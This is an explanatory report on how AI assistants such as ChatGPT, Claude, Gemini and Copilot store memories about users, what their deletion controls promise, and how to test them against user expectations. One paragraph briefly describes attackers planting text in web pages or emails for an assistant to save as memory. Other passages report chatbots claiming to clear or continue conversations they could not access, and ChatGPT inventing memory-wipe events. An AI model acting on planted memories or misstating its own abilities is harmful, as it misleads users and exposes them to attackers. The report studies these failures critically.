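# Testing whether AI assistants' memory controls and deletion do what users expect

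## What an assistant stores about a user and what its controls promise

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The best known include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. All four can carry information about a person from one conversation into later ones, a feature their makers call memory. Someone who mentions a job, a child's name or an illness in March may get an answer in May that takes it into account. Each provider (the company that runs an assistant and holds its users' data) offers memory controls, which are settings that show what the assistant has kept, switch memory off, or delete some or all of it.

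Anyone with an account can try to test whether an assistant's memory and deletion controls work, but the test needs an expected result to measure against. "Delete" means different things on different buttons, depending on what the provider stores and which copy each button removes.

### How a program that keeps nothing seems to remember

The part of an assistant that writes the answers is a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The model is stateless, which means that it keeps nothing from one request to the next. Even within a single conversation, the surrounding software sends the model the earlier messages again along with each new one. If something seems to survive from an earlier week, that is because software outside the model stored it in a database, the memory store, and put it back into the model's input.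 (Providers may also train later models on users' chats. That is a separate route, with its own settings.)

Suppose a user asking about a dental appointment types "I am allergic to penicillin". The provider stores that message in the chat history. The message is the source record, which is the original message or file in which the user gave the information. A derived copy is anything software later makes from the source record that still contains the information.

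The first derived copy may appear within seconds, when the model writes a short note for the memory store. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a security researcher's examination of ChatGPT from May 2025, shows such notes as dated one-line statements, for example that the user lives in Seattle. The allergy would be stored as another line. A second copy can come from a background process that condenses many chats into a profile of the user. The profile might state the allergy in its own sentence, or it might say only that the user has asked about dental treatment and drug reactions. The researcher's profile held 15 notes on how to answer, 8 on past topics and 14 on the user's life and work.

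Assistants can also search old conversations. Software can turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text and lets a search find similar texts. It can then match a question about antibiotics to a message about penicillin, even though the two share no word. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* uses the usual term for the general technique, retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Anthropic does not describe the index behind its search, but embeddings are the common choice.

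Weeks later the same user asks what to take for strep throat. The software assembles the model's input from the provider's general instructions, the saved notes, the profile, perhaps some search results, and finally the question. Because the input includes the line about the allergy, the model can warn against amoxicillin, a drug in the penicillin family. The provider stores that reply too, so the allergy is now also recorded in a chat about sore throats, which the user may not think of when deleting information about the allergy.

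Providers confirm the outline. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explained in June 2026 that relevant information from past conversations may go into new ones, and Microsoft describes saved memories as part of the context from which Copilot generates its responses. The finer detail comes from Embrace The Red, where a researcher asked ChatGPT to print its own input and checked the results on two accounts. One section covered about 40 recent chats and held everything the user had typed but none of ChatGPT's replies. The researcher saw no sign that ChatGPT was searching past chats, as it could not answer three questions about specific conversations from about a year before. This evidence is limited because the model also invented details, such as "3 memory-wipe events" that had never happened, and because OpenAI has changed its memory system since the 2025 tests.

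Another assistant would handle the same sentence about penicillin differently. Claude does not save health topics to memory by default. A user can opt in, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as an example of what Claude will then keep. The original chat remains either way, and Anthropic's list of what chat search leaves out has no exclusion for chats that mention an illness. Gemini, by contrast, may use sensitive information from past chats whenever its memory is on, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Someone who told Claude about an allergy, deleted it, and found no trace in memory might have tested only Claude's default setting, because Claude had never saved the allergy there.

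### The kinds of memory

A saved memory is a short note about the user, kept as a separate item that the user can usually see and delete. ChatGPT saves one when the user asks, and sometimes without being asked. Copilot shows the notice "Memory updated" after saving something at the user's request. Claude writes its notes during the chat as short files, one per topic.

Chat-history memory is information that the assistant draws from past conversations without storing it as a visible item. ChatGPT gained it in April 2025. Until then, users could see what would carry over by reading their list of saved notes. Afterwards, ChatGPT could also draw on past chats through a profile that users could neither inspect nor edit, as Embrace The Red complained at the time. OpenAI still documents two switches from this arrangement, "Reference saved memories" and "Reference chat history". Microsoft calls what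 Copilot works out from old chats "inferences". Gemini relies on chat history even more. Google renamed its "past chats" feature "memory" in *Make the switch*. ConductAtlas (2026), which compares versions of companies' policies, found the same change in Google's privacy notice of 21 March 2026. The feature is on by default, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*.

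A memory summary is an overview of what the assistant stores about the user. ChatGPT's came with a new memory system in June 2026, according to Techlomedia's *ChatGPT gets smarter memory and a new page to manage what it remembers* (2026). The new system continually updates a broad summary, whereas the older one kept a list of separate notes. OpenAI reported that factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% and accuracy over long periods from 52.2% to 75.1%. These figures don't measure how well the system forgets. Some users can switch back to the old list, so two ChatGPT users may see different controls.

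Custom instructions are directions the user writes on purpose, such as "always give me vegetarian recipes". Google calls them "Instructions for Gemini", or "Saved info" in some regions, and keeps them until the user deletes them.

Assistants can also draw on material from outside their chats. ChatGPT can use files in the user's Library and content from connected apps such as Gmail. Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature can use Gmail, Google Photos, Search and YouTube. The source record may therefore be something the user never pasted into a conversation, such as a letter from a clinic.

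A temporary chat, which Anthropic calls an incognito chat, is a conversation that stays out of the assistant's memory and the visible chat history. Providers still keep a copy of the text for a time, for safety and other purposes.

### What each control promises

OpenAI and Anthropic each put most of their promises about memory on one long help page. These are OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* (as of late October 2026) and Anthropic's page on chat search and memory (as of 22 November). Google divides the subject among its privacy notice, *Use Gemini Apps*, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* and a page on managing activity. Microsoft's *Privacy controls* gives instructions for personal accounts. Microsoft has other instructions for Microsoft 365 accounts, which deal with chat history separately from saved memories and also cover temporary chats. The Copilot column below therefore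 combines two products and marks which is which.

| Control | OpenAI on ChatGPT, October 2026 | Anthropic on Claude, November 2026 | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch memory off | Past chats stay. Switching off "Reference chat history" schedules what ChatGPT drew from past chats for deletion within 30 days; saved memories stay. | "Pause" keeps existing memories but stops Claude using or adding to them. "Reset" deletes them. | Google, August 2026: a switch governs the use of past chats. Saved instructions stay until the user deletes them. | Microsoft, August 2026, personal accounts: saved memories stay. Microsoft, August 2026, Microsoft 365: switching off chat-history personalization deletes inferences, with removal after 30 days. |
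| Delete one memory | ChatGPT stops using that saved memory. Mentions in past chats stay. | Removes the topic from the list. | Google, August 2026: removes an item of saved info. | Microsoft, October 2026, Microsoft 365: removes the item from Copilot Memory. |
| Delete a chat | A separate saved memory made from the chat can remain. | Memory entries made from the chat remain. | Google, August 2026: stops Gemini personalizing with information from that chat. | Microsoft, August 2026, Microsoft 365: removes the chat from history. Microsoft advises this for a chat that Copilot should not reference. |
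| Delete everything | "Delete and turn off memory" deletes the remembered information shown in the summary. Past chats stay. | "Reset memory" permanently deletes all memories, including those of projects. | Google, July 2026: "All time" deletes all Gemini activity. Public links to shared chats stay. | Microsoft, August 2026, personal accounts: "Delete all memories" clears saved memories. Clearing the chat history is a separate step. |
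| Use a temporary chat | Creates no memories. It can use existing ones unless the user picks "Unpersonalized" at the start. | Enters neither memory nor the chat history. | Google, August 2026: no personalized answers, and nothing saved for later personalization. | Microsoft, February 2026, work or school accounts: neither uses nor updates memory. |
| Ask the assistant to forget | Removes a saved memory. A request not to mention something leaves its source in place. | The change applies from the next conversation. | Google, August 2026: a user can ask Gemini to remember; the documented way to delete is through settings. | Microsoft, October 2026, Microsoft 365: Copilot removes saved memories when asked. |

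These are the companies' statements of intent, not observations of what their systems do. They differ enough that experience with one assistant is a poor guide to another. The clearest example is deleting a chat, which is the documented way to stop Gemini from using a fact from that chat but leaves the memory entry in place in Claude. Someone who moved from Gemini to Claude and kept deleting chats for this purpose would leave the memory entries from those chats intact.

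If a user turns chat-history personalization back on before Microsoft's 30-day removal period ends, Copilot cancels the deletion and restores the inferences. A tester who turns the setting back on after a week to check whether Copilot still has the fact may therefore find it only because doing so cancelled the deletion.

Many of the differences between these controls lie in whether they stop the assistant from writing to memory, reading from it, or both. A ChatGPT temporary chat doesn't write to memory but can still read from it. Turning off Personal Intelligence for one Gemini chat does the reverse. Google explained in March 2026 that this keeps past chats and connected apps out of the answers, but that Gemini may still save the chat and use it to personalize another. Claude's switch for a single chat stops both reading from memory and writing to it. However, the chat stays in the history,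 and Claude can find it by searching from a later conversation, since chat search has a separate switch.

The wording also changes fast. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic's help page told organizations that switching memory off would immediately and permanently delete every member's memories if an owner did it. By 22 November, Anthropic had changed the page to say that switching memory off for an organization deletes nothing, that Claude can use the memories again if an owner switches it back on, and that members can neither view nor delete their own in the meantime. The August page also described an older version of Claude's memory, still in use at some organizations, in which deleting a conversation did remove its content from the memory summary. Microsoft made a similar change. It wrote that Copilot in its older consumer app would "forget its memories" when the user switched personalization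 and memory off, but in the August 2026 app, saved memories stay until the user deletes them. A test result therefore means little without a dated copy of the promise being tested and a record of which version of the product the account had.

### Why one fact may need several deletions

OpenAI's October page is unusually explicit that one fact can be stored in many places. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a saved memory's information from its sources to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, then remove the information from anywhere else it appears. The places it lists include the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, Library files and connected apps.

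Suppose the penicillin allergy now appears in a saved memory, the original chat about the dentist and the later one about the sore throat. If the user deletes only the dentist chat, the saved memory can survive because it is a separate item, and ChatGPT may bring up the allergy the next time the user asks about antibiotics. If the user deletes only the saved memory, ChatGPT stops using it but can still draw on both chats when "Reference chat history" is on. Deleting the memory and the dentist chat still leaves the sore-throat chat. The short version of OpenAI's advice, on its June page, was to delete the saved memory and the chat where the user originally shared the fact. That is enough for a fact that came up once, but not for one that the user or the assistant repeated.

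The "Don't mention this again" button deletes none of these copies. OpenAI states that it reduces future references to the information and leaves the original source unchanged. This is suppression, which stops the assistant from mentioning information that is still stored. Suppression may be enough for a user who wants reminders to stop after a bereavement, for example, but not for someone who wants the information deleted. Users can easily confuse suppression with deletion when they make requests in conversation. According to OpenAI, asking ChatGPT to forget a saved memory deletes it, whereas asking it not to use the information in future changes only how it personalizes its answers. A user who types "please forget about my allergy and don't bring it up" has asked for both, and cannot tell from the reply which of them happened.

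Clearing everything at once can also leave information behind. "Delete and turn off memory" leaves past chats in place, and if the user later turns Memory on again, ChatGPT may create new remembered information from those that remain. The allergy could return without anyone mentioning it again. OpenAI also warns that deletions take a while to propagate but doesn't say how long, so an answer that mentions penicillin an hour after the deletion might reflect a failure or only a delay.

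Like OpenAI, Google and Microsoft require more than one step to remove a fact completely. For a fact that Gemini found in a connected app, Google tells the user to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app, because Gemini can still get the fact from either source if the other is removed. If the fact came from an email, Gemini's answers may not change until days after the user deletes that email. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft tells the user to delete the saved memory and then either switch off chat-history personalization, which deletes all inferences from past chats, or contact the organization's IT administrator. Microsoft does not say there whether deleting one chat removes an inference that Copilot has already drawn from it.

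### Lists that leave things out

A user who wants to find all these copies will probably start with the memory summary. OpenAI describes it as a high-level view and acknowledges that it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or derived from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. So ChatGPT may still have the allergy stored even if the summary does not mention it. OpenAI describes "Delete and turn off memory" as deleting the remembered information shown in the summary. Read literally, that promise does not cover details the summary leaves out, though OpenAI may well delete more than it promises.

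The other aid is Sources, a list that can appear below an answer and name the past chat, saved memory, file or email that contributed to it. When an unwelcome fact turns up in an answer, Sources can help the user find a copy to delete. OpenAI cautions that this list, too, may not show every factor that shaped a response. If ChatGPT advises against amoxicillin and Sources is empty, the advice could still have come from memory, or it could be a general caution that any careful answer about antibiotics would include.

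Gemini usually labels an answer that used saved info or past chats, but the label can be missing when it should appear or appear when it shouldn't. Google warns in *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* that the label is sometimes wrong. Users also have little of a memory list to check it against. In *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, Grush (2026) found that an activity log had largely replaced Gemini's once tidy list of memories.

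Anthropic makes the strongest claim of the four. Its page states that everything Claude remembers appears under Topics in the settings, where the user can read and delete it. This promise is more useful than OpenAI's because a tester can disprove it by finding one remembered fact that Topics does not list. The tester would first have to switch off chat search, which can retrieve text from old conversations that was never a topic.

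## Finding out what users expect, and what goes wrong when they are mistaken

Testers can learn from help pages how a provider says its memory controls behave, but users have their own expectations. If someone deletes a chat with Claude and a later answer still draws on it, Claude has behaved as Anthropic documents, because the memory entry from that chat stays. The person probably expected Claude to stop using anything from the deleted chat. Testing whether controls "work as users expect" therefore requires evidence of what users expect, which researchers have only begun to collect.

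### What people believe about memory

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27 and mostly students, about ChatGPT's memory. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) The researchers sorted the answers into four mental models, or people's own ideas of how the memory works.

Some participants thought ChatGPT's memory lasted for only one chat, so it could use what they had typed in the current window but started each new chat from nothing. Others thought memory was part of the training data, so their chats went into the model itself and might reach strangers through it. A third view was that memory actively picks out or condenses what matters. One participant with a background in software engineering came close to describing how saved memories work, saying that the model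 extracts points and puts them in a separate "memory". Many participants said they had no clear idea, and one was unsure whether ChatGPT had a memory function at all.

Whether a belief about memory is correct can depend on the product. The belief that memory is a one-chat buffer accurately describes ChatGPT before it had memory, and an account with every memory setting off. The belief that memory works through training data confuses memory with model training, which has its own settings. Someone who believes this may conclude that deleting a memory is pointless, or that successfully deleting it also removes the information from the model.

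Zhang and colleagues do not report how many participants held each view, and 18 young, well-educated users of one product could not show how common each view is among users generally. The interviews are more useful as a list of beliefs to test. For example, one participant doubted that deleting a memory in the app also deleted it from the company's database. Others had barely looked at the controls, including one who had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it.

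Chat logs record what people do when nobody is interviewing them. For *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched 11,429 English-language conversations about Python programming that anonymous users had with a free chatbot in 2023 and 2024. The chatbot kept nothing between conversations, so users were mistaken if they made a request that relied on an earlier conversation. A language model picked out candidates, and the researchers reviewed 754 of them by hand. In 450, the user seemed to expect an ability that the chatbot lacked, most often access to the internet. The user assumed that the chatbot remembered an earlier chat in only 8 conversations, and tried to reset the conversation in 5, usually by typing "clear".

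These low counts do not show that mistakes about memory are rare. A user who wrongly believes that an assistant forgets has no reason to say so in a message, so the logs mostly show the opposite belief, that it remembers. The researchers also had to infer beliefs from wording, and someone who asks "do you remember our last convo?" may only be checking whether the assistant does.

In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 people in the United States who had told an assistant something and later wished it would forget. Some had found out only afterwards that the assistant had kept the information. People wanted it to forget diagnoses and account numbers, but also their loneliness, low opinion of themselves and conflicts with other people. The researchers recruited only people with such an experience, so the study does not measure how common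 the wish is.

In a second study, Xu and colleagues gave 15 people a prototype assistant with ordinary memory controls and asked them to deal with a disclosure they did not want kept. Three found the memory page, seven asked the assistant to forget or stop keeping the information, and two deleted the conversation. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that testing only the settings controls would miss what many people do first. Asking the assistant to forget may achieve little, since *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) found that asking ChatGPT to forget a fact did not remove it.

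### What ChatGPT had saved about real users

To compare such beliefs with what assistants store, researchers have asked people to donate their own data. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, who had obtained them under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Sixty-five of the donors had a total of 2,050 saved memories. To find out who had prompted each memory, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for terms such as "remember", "store" and "forget". Only 84 of the memories, or 4%, followed a message with such a term. The paper's best-known figure, that ChatGPT created 96% of the memories without a request, comes from this search.

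The figure is rough because people can make requests without using the search terms the paper lists. Those terms are in English, while 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. The figure also counts memories rather than people. Twenty-five donors had made at least one request, so a good share of them knew they could. A memory saved without a request doesn't mean ChatGPT broke a promise, because OpenAI's documentation said it might save useful details without being asked.

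OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. But Dash and colleagues found that 7% of the memories contained data that the GDPR singles out for special protection, such as health or religion. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of participants. GPT-4o classified the memories and agreed with the human annotators 74% of the time on average, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

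Most memories stayed close to what the user had typed. GPT-4o rated 77% of them as stated directly or paraphrased, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. In one example, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved a memory that the user likes Nirvana. The guess is reasonable, but it is a derived copy that the user would not think to look for because they never said it.

Memories in a larger collection were more mundane. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, used GPT-5 to label 12,112 memories from 766 people. About 65% held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style, such as a wish for concise replies. A few were far more sensitive, including a student's database username and password, a list of medicines with doses, and a record of missed mortgage payments. Another 5.8% of the memories identified somebody other than the user, for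 example by giving a child's name and age. Those people can't have expectations about a memory they don't know exists. Garimella presents these findings as a first pass that still needs checking.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) focuses on health, using 179,057 conversations from 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and 7,051 memory entries from 766 of those users. The donors are probably the same as Garimella's, since the number of people with memories is identical and the paper cites a dataset that Garimella helped build. The two analyses should therefore not count as independent confirmation of each other.

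Zaman and Hoque searched for requests in several languages, allowed for misspellings, and found that 4.6% of entries came from a request. Garimella reports 0.6% but does not explain the method for identifying requests. The estimated share depends heavily on the method, although every estimate so far is below 5%.

Zaman and Hoque's figures on health are harder to use. They classify 41% of the memory entries as health disclosures but give 82% of entries the lowest risk score, which is meant for text without personal health data. At least 1,608 entries must therefore have received both labels. This may be partly because the largest health category, with 62% of the disclosures, consists of details such as age, gender and occupation. Only 125 entries described symptoms, and 135 concerned stigmatized conditions such as addiction.

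The paper also argues that memory turns passing complaints into lasting traits, for instance by recording a "persistent dry cough" that the user had asked about once. This would matter a great deal to someone who expects a question about a cough to be forgotten when the chat ends. The researchers give examples, with details changed to protect the donors, but do not report how often this happens. High-risk material made up about 3.6% of both the conversations and the memories, which does not suggest that ChatGPT saved it disproportionately.

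All of these samples consist of people who chose to donate their data, which affects who is included. Dash and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. This excluded occasional users, so the sample probably overstates how much ChatGPT has saved about an ordinary user. Zaman and Hoque excluded people with 10 or fewer messages. They also required donors to export their own data, and they acknowledge that this favors people with technical skills, who may also know more about memory settings. But people with the most to hide may have declined to donate, or deleted chats beforehand, which would make the memories look less sensitive than they are. Donated data alone cannot show which effect is larger.

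A bigger gap is that none of the three analyses asked the donors what they believed. Zaman and Hoque write that users expect health questions to stay within one chat, but they take this from earlier research and did not measure it. Together, the Chinese interviews and the donated memories make a mismatch likely, but they don't show that any particular person was mistaken. A better study would show donors their own memories and ask which ones they had expected to find.

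The analyses also cover only saved memories from ChatGPT's older system, not the profile that ChatGPT built from past chats. Zaman and Hoque say that, as far as they know, the current data export no longer includes memory entries. If so, nobody can repeat these studies in the same way on the newer system.

### When users think the assistant has forgotten

The most obvious danger of this mistake is oversharing. Zhang and colleagues argue that people who think of memory as a buffer for one chat feel falsely secure and will reveal more. This is an inference, since they did not compare how much different participants disclosed.

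*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support. It surveyed 354 adults in the United States who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. Participants imagined a new chatbot with one privacy control at a time and rated how the control would change their willingness to use it. Options to delete conversations or the whole account raised willingness most, ahead of technically stronger protections such as processing everything on the user's own device. Many participants still doubted that the controls would work as promised. The survey measured stated attitudes to an imaginary product, but if these carry over to real behavior, a delete button encourages people to confide in an assistant. If the button then removes less than they think, they face a risk they never agreed to.

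Shared accounts add another kind of exposure. Suppose one partner in a couple who share a ChatGPT account asks about early pregnancy, then deletes the chat to hide it from the other. A saved memory made from that chat can remain, and when the other partner asks for dinner ideas, ChatGPT may explain that it has left out soft cheese because of the pregnancy. Xu and colleagues cite research in which people who shared accounts deleted sensitive questions, used temporary chats or kept private matters to themselves because others could see the history. Users who delete a question may be thinking only of the copy in that visible history.

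Users who wrongly believe an assistant has forgotten something can also get worse answers. A new chat can still draw on saved notes and past chats, so a user who starts one to get a second opinion on a business plan may get an answer shaped by the assistant's notes from the first conversation, and may mistake its agreement for independent confirmation. Typing "clear" does even less than starting a new chat, because the earlier messages stay in the same chat. In one case that O'Brien and colleagues describe, the chatbot replied "Understood!" and offered further help. It did not explain in any of the five cases that no such command existed.

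An old instruction can be especially hard to notice. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants complained that ChatGPT kept changing code to fit the first requirement, and got around this by starting over in a new environment. This suggests that the requirement was only in the open conversation. If ChatGPT had saved it as a memory, it would have carried over to the new chat. A note that the user wants vegetarian recipes, saved when a friend came to stay, could keep excluding meat dishes for months. The user would see good recipes and no sign that others were missing.

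Saved text can also come from an attacker, who hides it in a web page, email or document for the assistant to read and save. Xu and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated attacks on persistent memory in experiments and in deployed products. A user who notices strange answers and starts a new chat does not remove the planted text, because the software loads it again like any other saved memory. The user has to find and delete the planted memory, and also deal with the page or message it came from, in case the assistant reads that again.

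### When users think the assistant remembers

Users who make the opposite mistake rely on context that the assistant doesn't have. Someone who once told Claude about a penicillin allergy may ask months later what to take for an infection, and not mention the allergy because they think Claude remembers it. With its default settings, Claude will then answer as if they had no allergies, unless it happens to search the old chat. The same thing can happen to someone who mentioned the allergy in a temporary chat, or who cleared all memories to get rid of something else.

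Assistants do not always correct the mistake. One user in O'Brien and colleagues' logs said that a laptop had died in the middle of an earlier conversation about physics. The chatbot had no access to that conversation, but it asked whether the user would like to continue it. Another user insisted that they had been working on code with the chatbot and that it already had the script. In other cases the chatbot did say that it kept nothing between chats, or asked for the missing details, and the user supplied them. The researchers did not trace any of this to a harmful decision. In programming, the mistake usually wastes a few messages. It could do more harm when users seek medical or legal advice, because an answer that ignores a missing fact can look complete.

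A person can hold both mistaken beliefs about the same assistant. For example, they may trust it to remember an allergy that it never saved and to forget a quarrel with a colleague that it saved.

### Dependence, delusion and crisis

Memory could make conversations with a distressed person worse. A note that the user believes a neighbor is spying on them would carry over into the next chat, where the assistant might treat the belief as fact. Memory could also help if knowing about an earlier crisis led the assistant to respond with more care.

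Donated memories show that assistants store this kind of material. In Dash and colleagues' sample, ChatGPT had recorded that one user felt lonely despite having friends and family, and that another relied heavily on its advice because of limited access to doctors. Garimella used a language model to profile 577 users from their stored memories, and it classified 46 of them (8%) as dependent on ChatGPT for mental-health support. These findings don't show that memory made anyone's difficulties worse, because lonely people may rely more on a chatbot and therefore leave more memories about loneliness.

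Kwesi and colleagues mention that in January 2026 Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots, settled the first wave of lawsuits alleging that such chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides. A settlement does not establish that an allegation is true, and their brief account does not single out memory as a cause. They also refer to support groups for people affected by what members call "AI delusions or spirals", and to a study of the companion app Replika that found emotional dependence resembling an unhealthy human relationship. This is background to their survey, which asked how willing people were to use chatbots and did not measure dependence, delusion or crisis.

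Causal evidence would require a comparison in which only memory differs, for example between similar groups of users with the feature on and off. More modestly, Garimella suggests giving an assistant different sets of invented memories, asking the same questions each time, and measuring how the answers change. This would be much safer than experimenting on people in distress, but it would not show how the changed answers would affect real users.

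### Whether visible memory corrects mistaken beliefs

Participants in these studies often wanted to see more of what the assistant was doing. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees complained that ChatGPT showed what it had saved but not which memory it had used. There is a strong case for letting users inspect memory, because someone who can read an entry, see which conversation it came from and watch it disappear can check the provider's claim and has a reason to trust it.

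Xu and colleagues built a prototype, FENCE, to try out a related idea. Users choose the kinds of information they want kept out of memory, such as health or family matters. When a conversation touches on one of them, a banner names the category and states that the app is keeping the conversation out of memory. The 15 participants did the same task with FENCE and with ordinary controls. Twelve found FENCE's memory behavior easier to understand, and the median trust rating rose from 3 to 4. Xu and colleagues also cite a pilot study in which invisible memory lowered people's opinion of a chatbot and visible memory raised it.

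FENCE changed what the app stored as well as what it displayed, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the banner. The participants also rated their own understanding, and nobody checked whether they could now predict correctly what the app would remember, so the ratings may not reflect how well they understood it.

For the same reason, higher trust is a poor goal in itself. A tidy list that leaves things out, as ChatGPT's memory summary may, could raise trust as much as a complete one. Kwesi and colleagues cite earlier research on a "control paradox", in which giving people more control over their data led them to take more risks with it. An incomplete list might therefore do more harm than no list if people confide more because of it. Visible memory deserves trust only to the extent that it is complete, which a tester can check.

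A memory page also doesn't help people who never open it, and only 3 of Xu and colleagues' 15 participants found theirs. Zaman and Hoque propose a short notice in the chat that shows the item just saved and lets the user undo it. ChatGPT already had a "memory updated" notice, but it did not appear every time in the researchers' own trials. Users could reasonably take a missing notice to mean that ChatGPT had saved nothing.

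An even easier fix would be to reword the box that asks a user to confirm the deletion of a chat. It could add that memories made from the chat will stay, with a link to them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend explaining a tool's abilities outside the conversation, because the model's own replies about them are so unreliable. A plain sentence beside the button would probably help, but none of these studies tested new wording on users of a commercial assistant. A provider could find out quickly by showing two versions of the box to different users and asking each group what will happen next.

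### Turning expectations into test statements

Several of Xu and colleagues' participants had begun to test the assistant on their own. One asked it to forget a phone number, received a confirmation, and immediately asked for the number again. The assistant said it did not remember, but the participant could still see the number on the screen and did not believe the assistant. The participant was right to be suspicious, because the number was still in the model's input. For the same reason, asking again in the same chat was a weak test, which could show at most that the assistant was withholding the number.

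Another participant had a better plan. They would open a new chat and ask about two earlier conversations, only one of which FENCE had protected. If the assistant recalled only the unprotected one, that would be some evidence that FENCE had worked.

A test statement turns an expectation like theirs into a claim that an observation could contradict. The simplest way to collect the raw material is to show people a control, before they have read any help page, and ask what will be different after they use it. Their answers might lead to statements such as these:

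| What the user believes | Test statement | Result that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Each chat is separate | What I say in this chat will not affect a new one. | A new chat uses a detail that I gave only in the old one. |
| Deleting a chat deletes what came from it | After I delete this chat, no later answer will use it. | A later answer uses a detail that I gave only in the deleted chat. |
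| The assistant forgets when I ask | After it confirms that it has forgotten a fact, the fact is gone from the memory page and from new chats. | The fact is still on the page, or a new chat uses it. |
| The memory page shows everything | Every fact about me that a new chat uses is on the page. | A new chat uses a fact that the page does not list. |
| The assistant will remember what matters | If I mention my allergy today, it will take it into account next month. | Next month's advice ignores the allergy. |

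Even a plain statement like "after I delete this chat, no later answer will use it" must be made more precise before anyone can test it. "Later" needs a specific time, because providers warn that some deletions don't take effect for days. "It" could mean the exact words of the chat or the facts in them, which the user may have repeated elsewhere. "Use" is the hardest to define. If the chat mentioned an antibiotic allergy, an answer uses the chat when it mentions the allergy, but also when it recommends a different antibiotic because of the allergy without saying so.

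The tester should then compare each statement with the provider's dated promise. If the two match but the product contradicts them, the provider has a fault to fix. If the product does what the provider promised but the user expected more, as with the deleted Claude chat, the software already matches its documentation, and the provider would have to change either what the button does or what people understand by it. The report should give the user's expectation and the provider's promise separately for every result, because "pass" or "fail" alone would hide the difference between these cases.

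## Deciding what must be gone before a memory counts as deleted

A tester checking the claim "after I delete this, the assistant no longer has it" must first decide what "has" means. The fact may be missing from the memory page but present in the database, or missing from the database but easy to work out from what remains. European law leaves unclear how thorough deletion must be, according to *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri, 2026). A provider might remove the data from every layer of storage, or only from the service that people use. The tester therefore has to choose a standard and state it with the result.

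### Six standards

The table lists six standards, roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Standard | What passing shows | What it leaves open | Who might ask for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item has left the screen | The memory page or chat list no longer displays it. | The assistant may still store and use it. | Someone hiding a question from a partner who shares the account. |
| The assistant no longer mentions it | The fact did not come up in the answers the tester saw. | The text may still be in the memory store, where another question could bring it out. | Someone tired of hearing about a diet they gave up. |
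| The source record is gone | The original message or file is out of the database. | Notes, summaries and replies made from it may remain. | Someone who pasted in the wrong document a moment ago. |
| Every derived copy is gone | Nothing made from the source record still carries the fact. | Other messages may give the fact away. | Someone who shared a password, which nobody could guess from other messages. |
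| The fact cannot be worked out | No combination of the remaining items implies it. | Useful information may have gone too. | Someone with a confidential deal to protect from colleagues who use the same assistant. |
| The assistant behaves as if it had never been told | Its memory and answers match those of an assistant that never received the fact. | It may still work the fact out from other messages. | Someone who wants a fresh opinion on a business plan. |

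People who regret telling an assistant something want different things. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, some worried that the assistant would use the information again. Others disliked that it still existed at all, and one described it as a persistent "digital file". Suppression would address only the first concern.

Researchers also use "forget" loosely. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with lasting memory, the dominant approach to forgetting is decay, in which software gives less weight to records it seldom uses. The records remain stored, and the right question can bring them back. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, distinguishes this from deletion, which changes what remains stored, active or recoverable. Yet its example of deletion, a system called Kumiho, keeps every old version of a memory and leaves outdated ones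 out of ordinary searches.

An assistant can also produce a fact it no longer stores. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about the underlying model. A model trained without any copyrighted image of Spiderman might still draw something that resembles him. One answer that seems to draw on a deleted fact therefore doesn't prove that the deletion failed.

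Even "the source record is gone" can mean either that searches no longer find the record or that its bytes have been erased from storage. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) explains that in common database software, a delete command hides a record from searches at once, but its bytes can stay in storage until a cleaning process runs. The delay matters to someone who fears a break-in at the provider, but hardly matters to someone who only wants better answers.

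### Secrets that survive in other messages

Suppose a provider removes the original message and every copy made from it. The user may still have given the fact away elsewhere without ever stating it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCUT*, built a test for this situation, using four terms:

- A disclosure is a message that states the secret.
- Evidence is a message that supports the secret without stating it.
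- A sufficient set is a group of evidence messages that together imply the secret, with none to spare.
- A cut is a group of evidence messages that includes at least one from every sufficient set.

To forget the secret, a deletion must contain every disclosure and hit every sufficient set. If D is the set of disclosures, X is everything the deletion removes, and 𝒮 is the collection of sufficient sets, the condition is:

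D ⊆ X, and X ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S in 𝒮.

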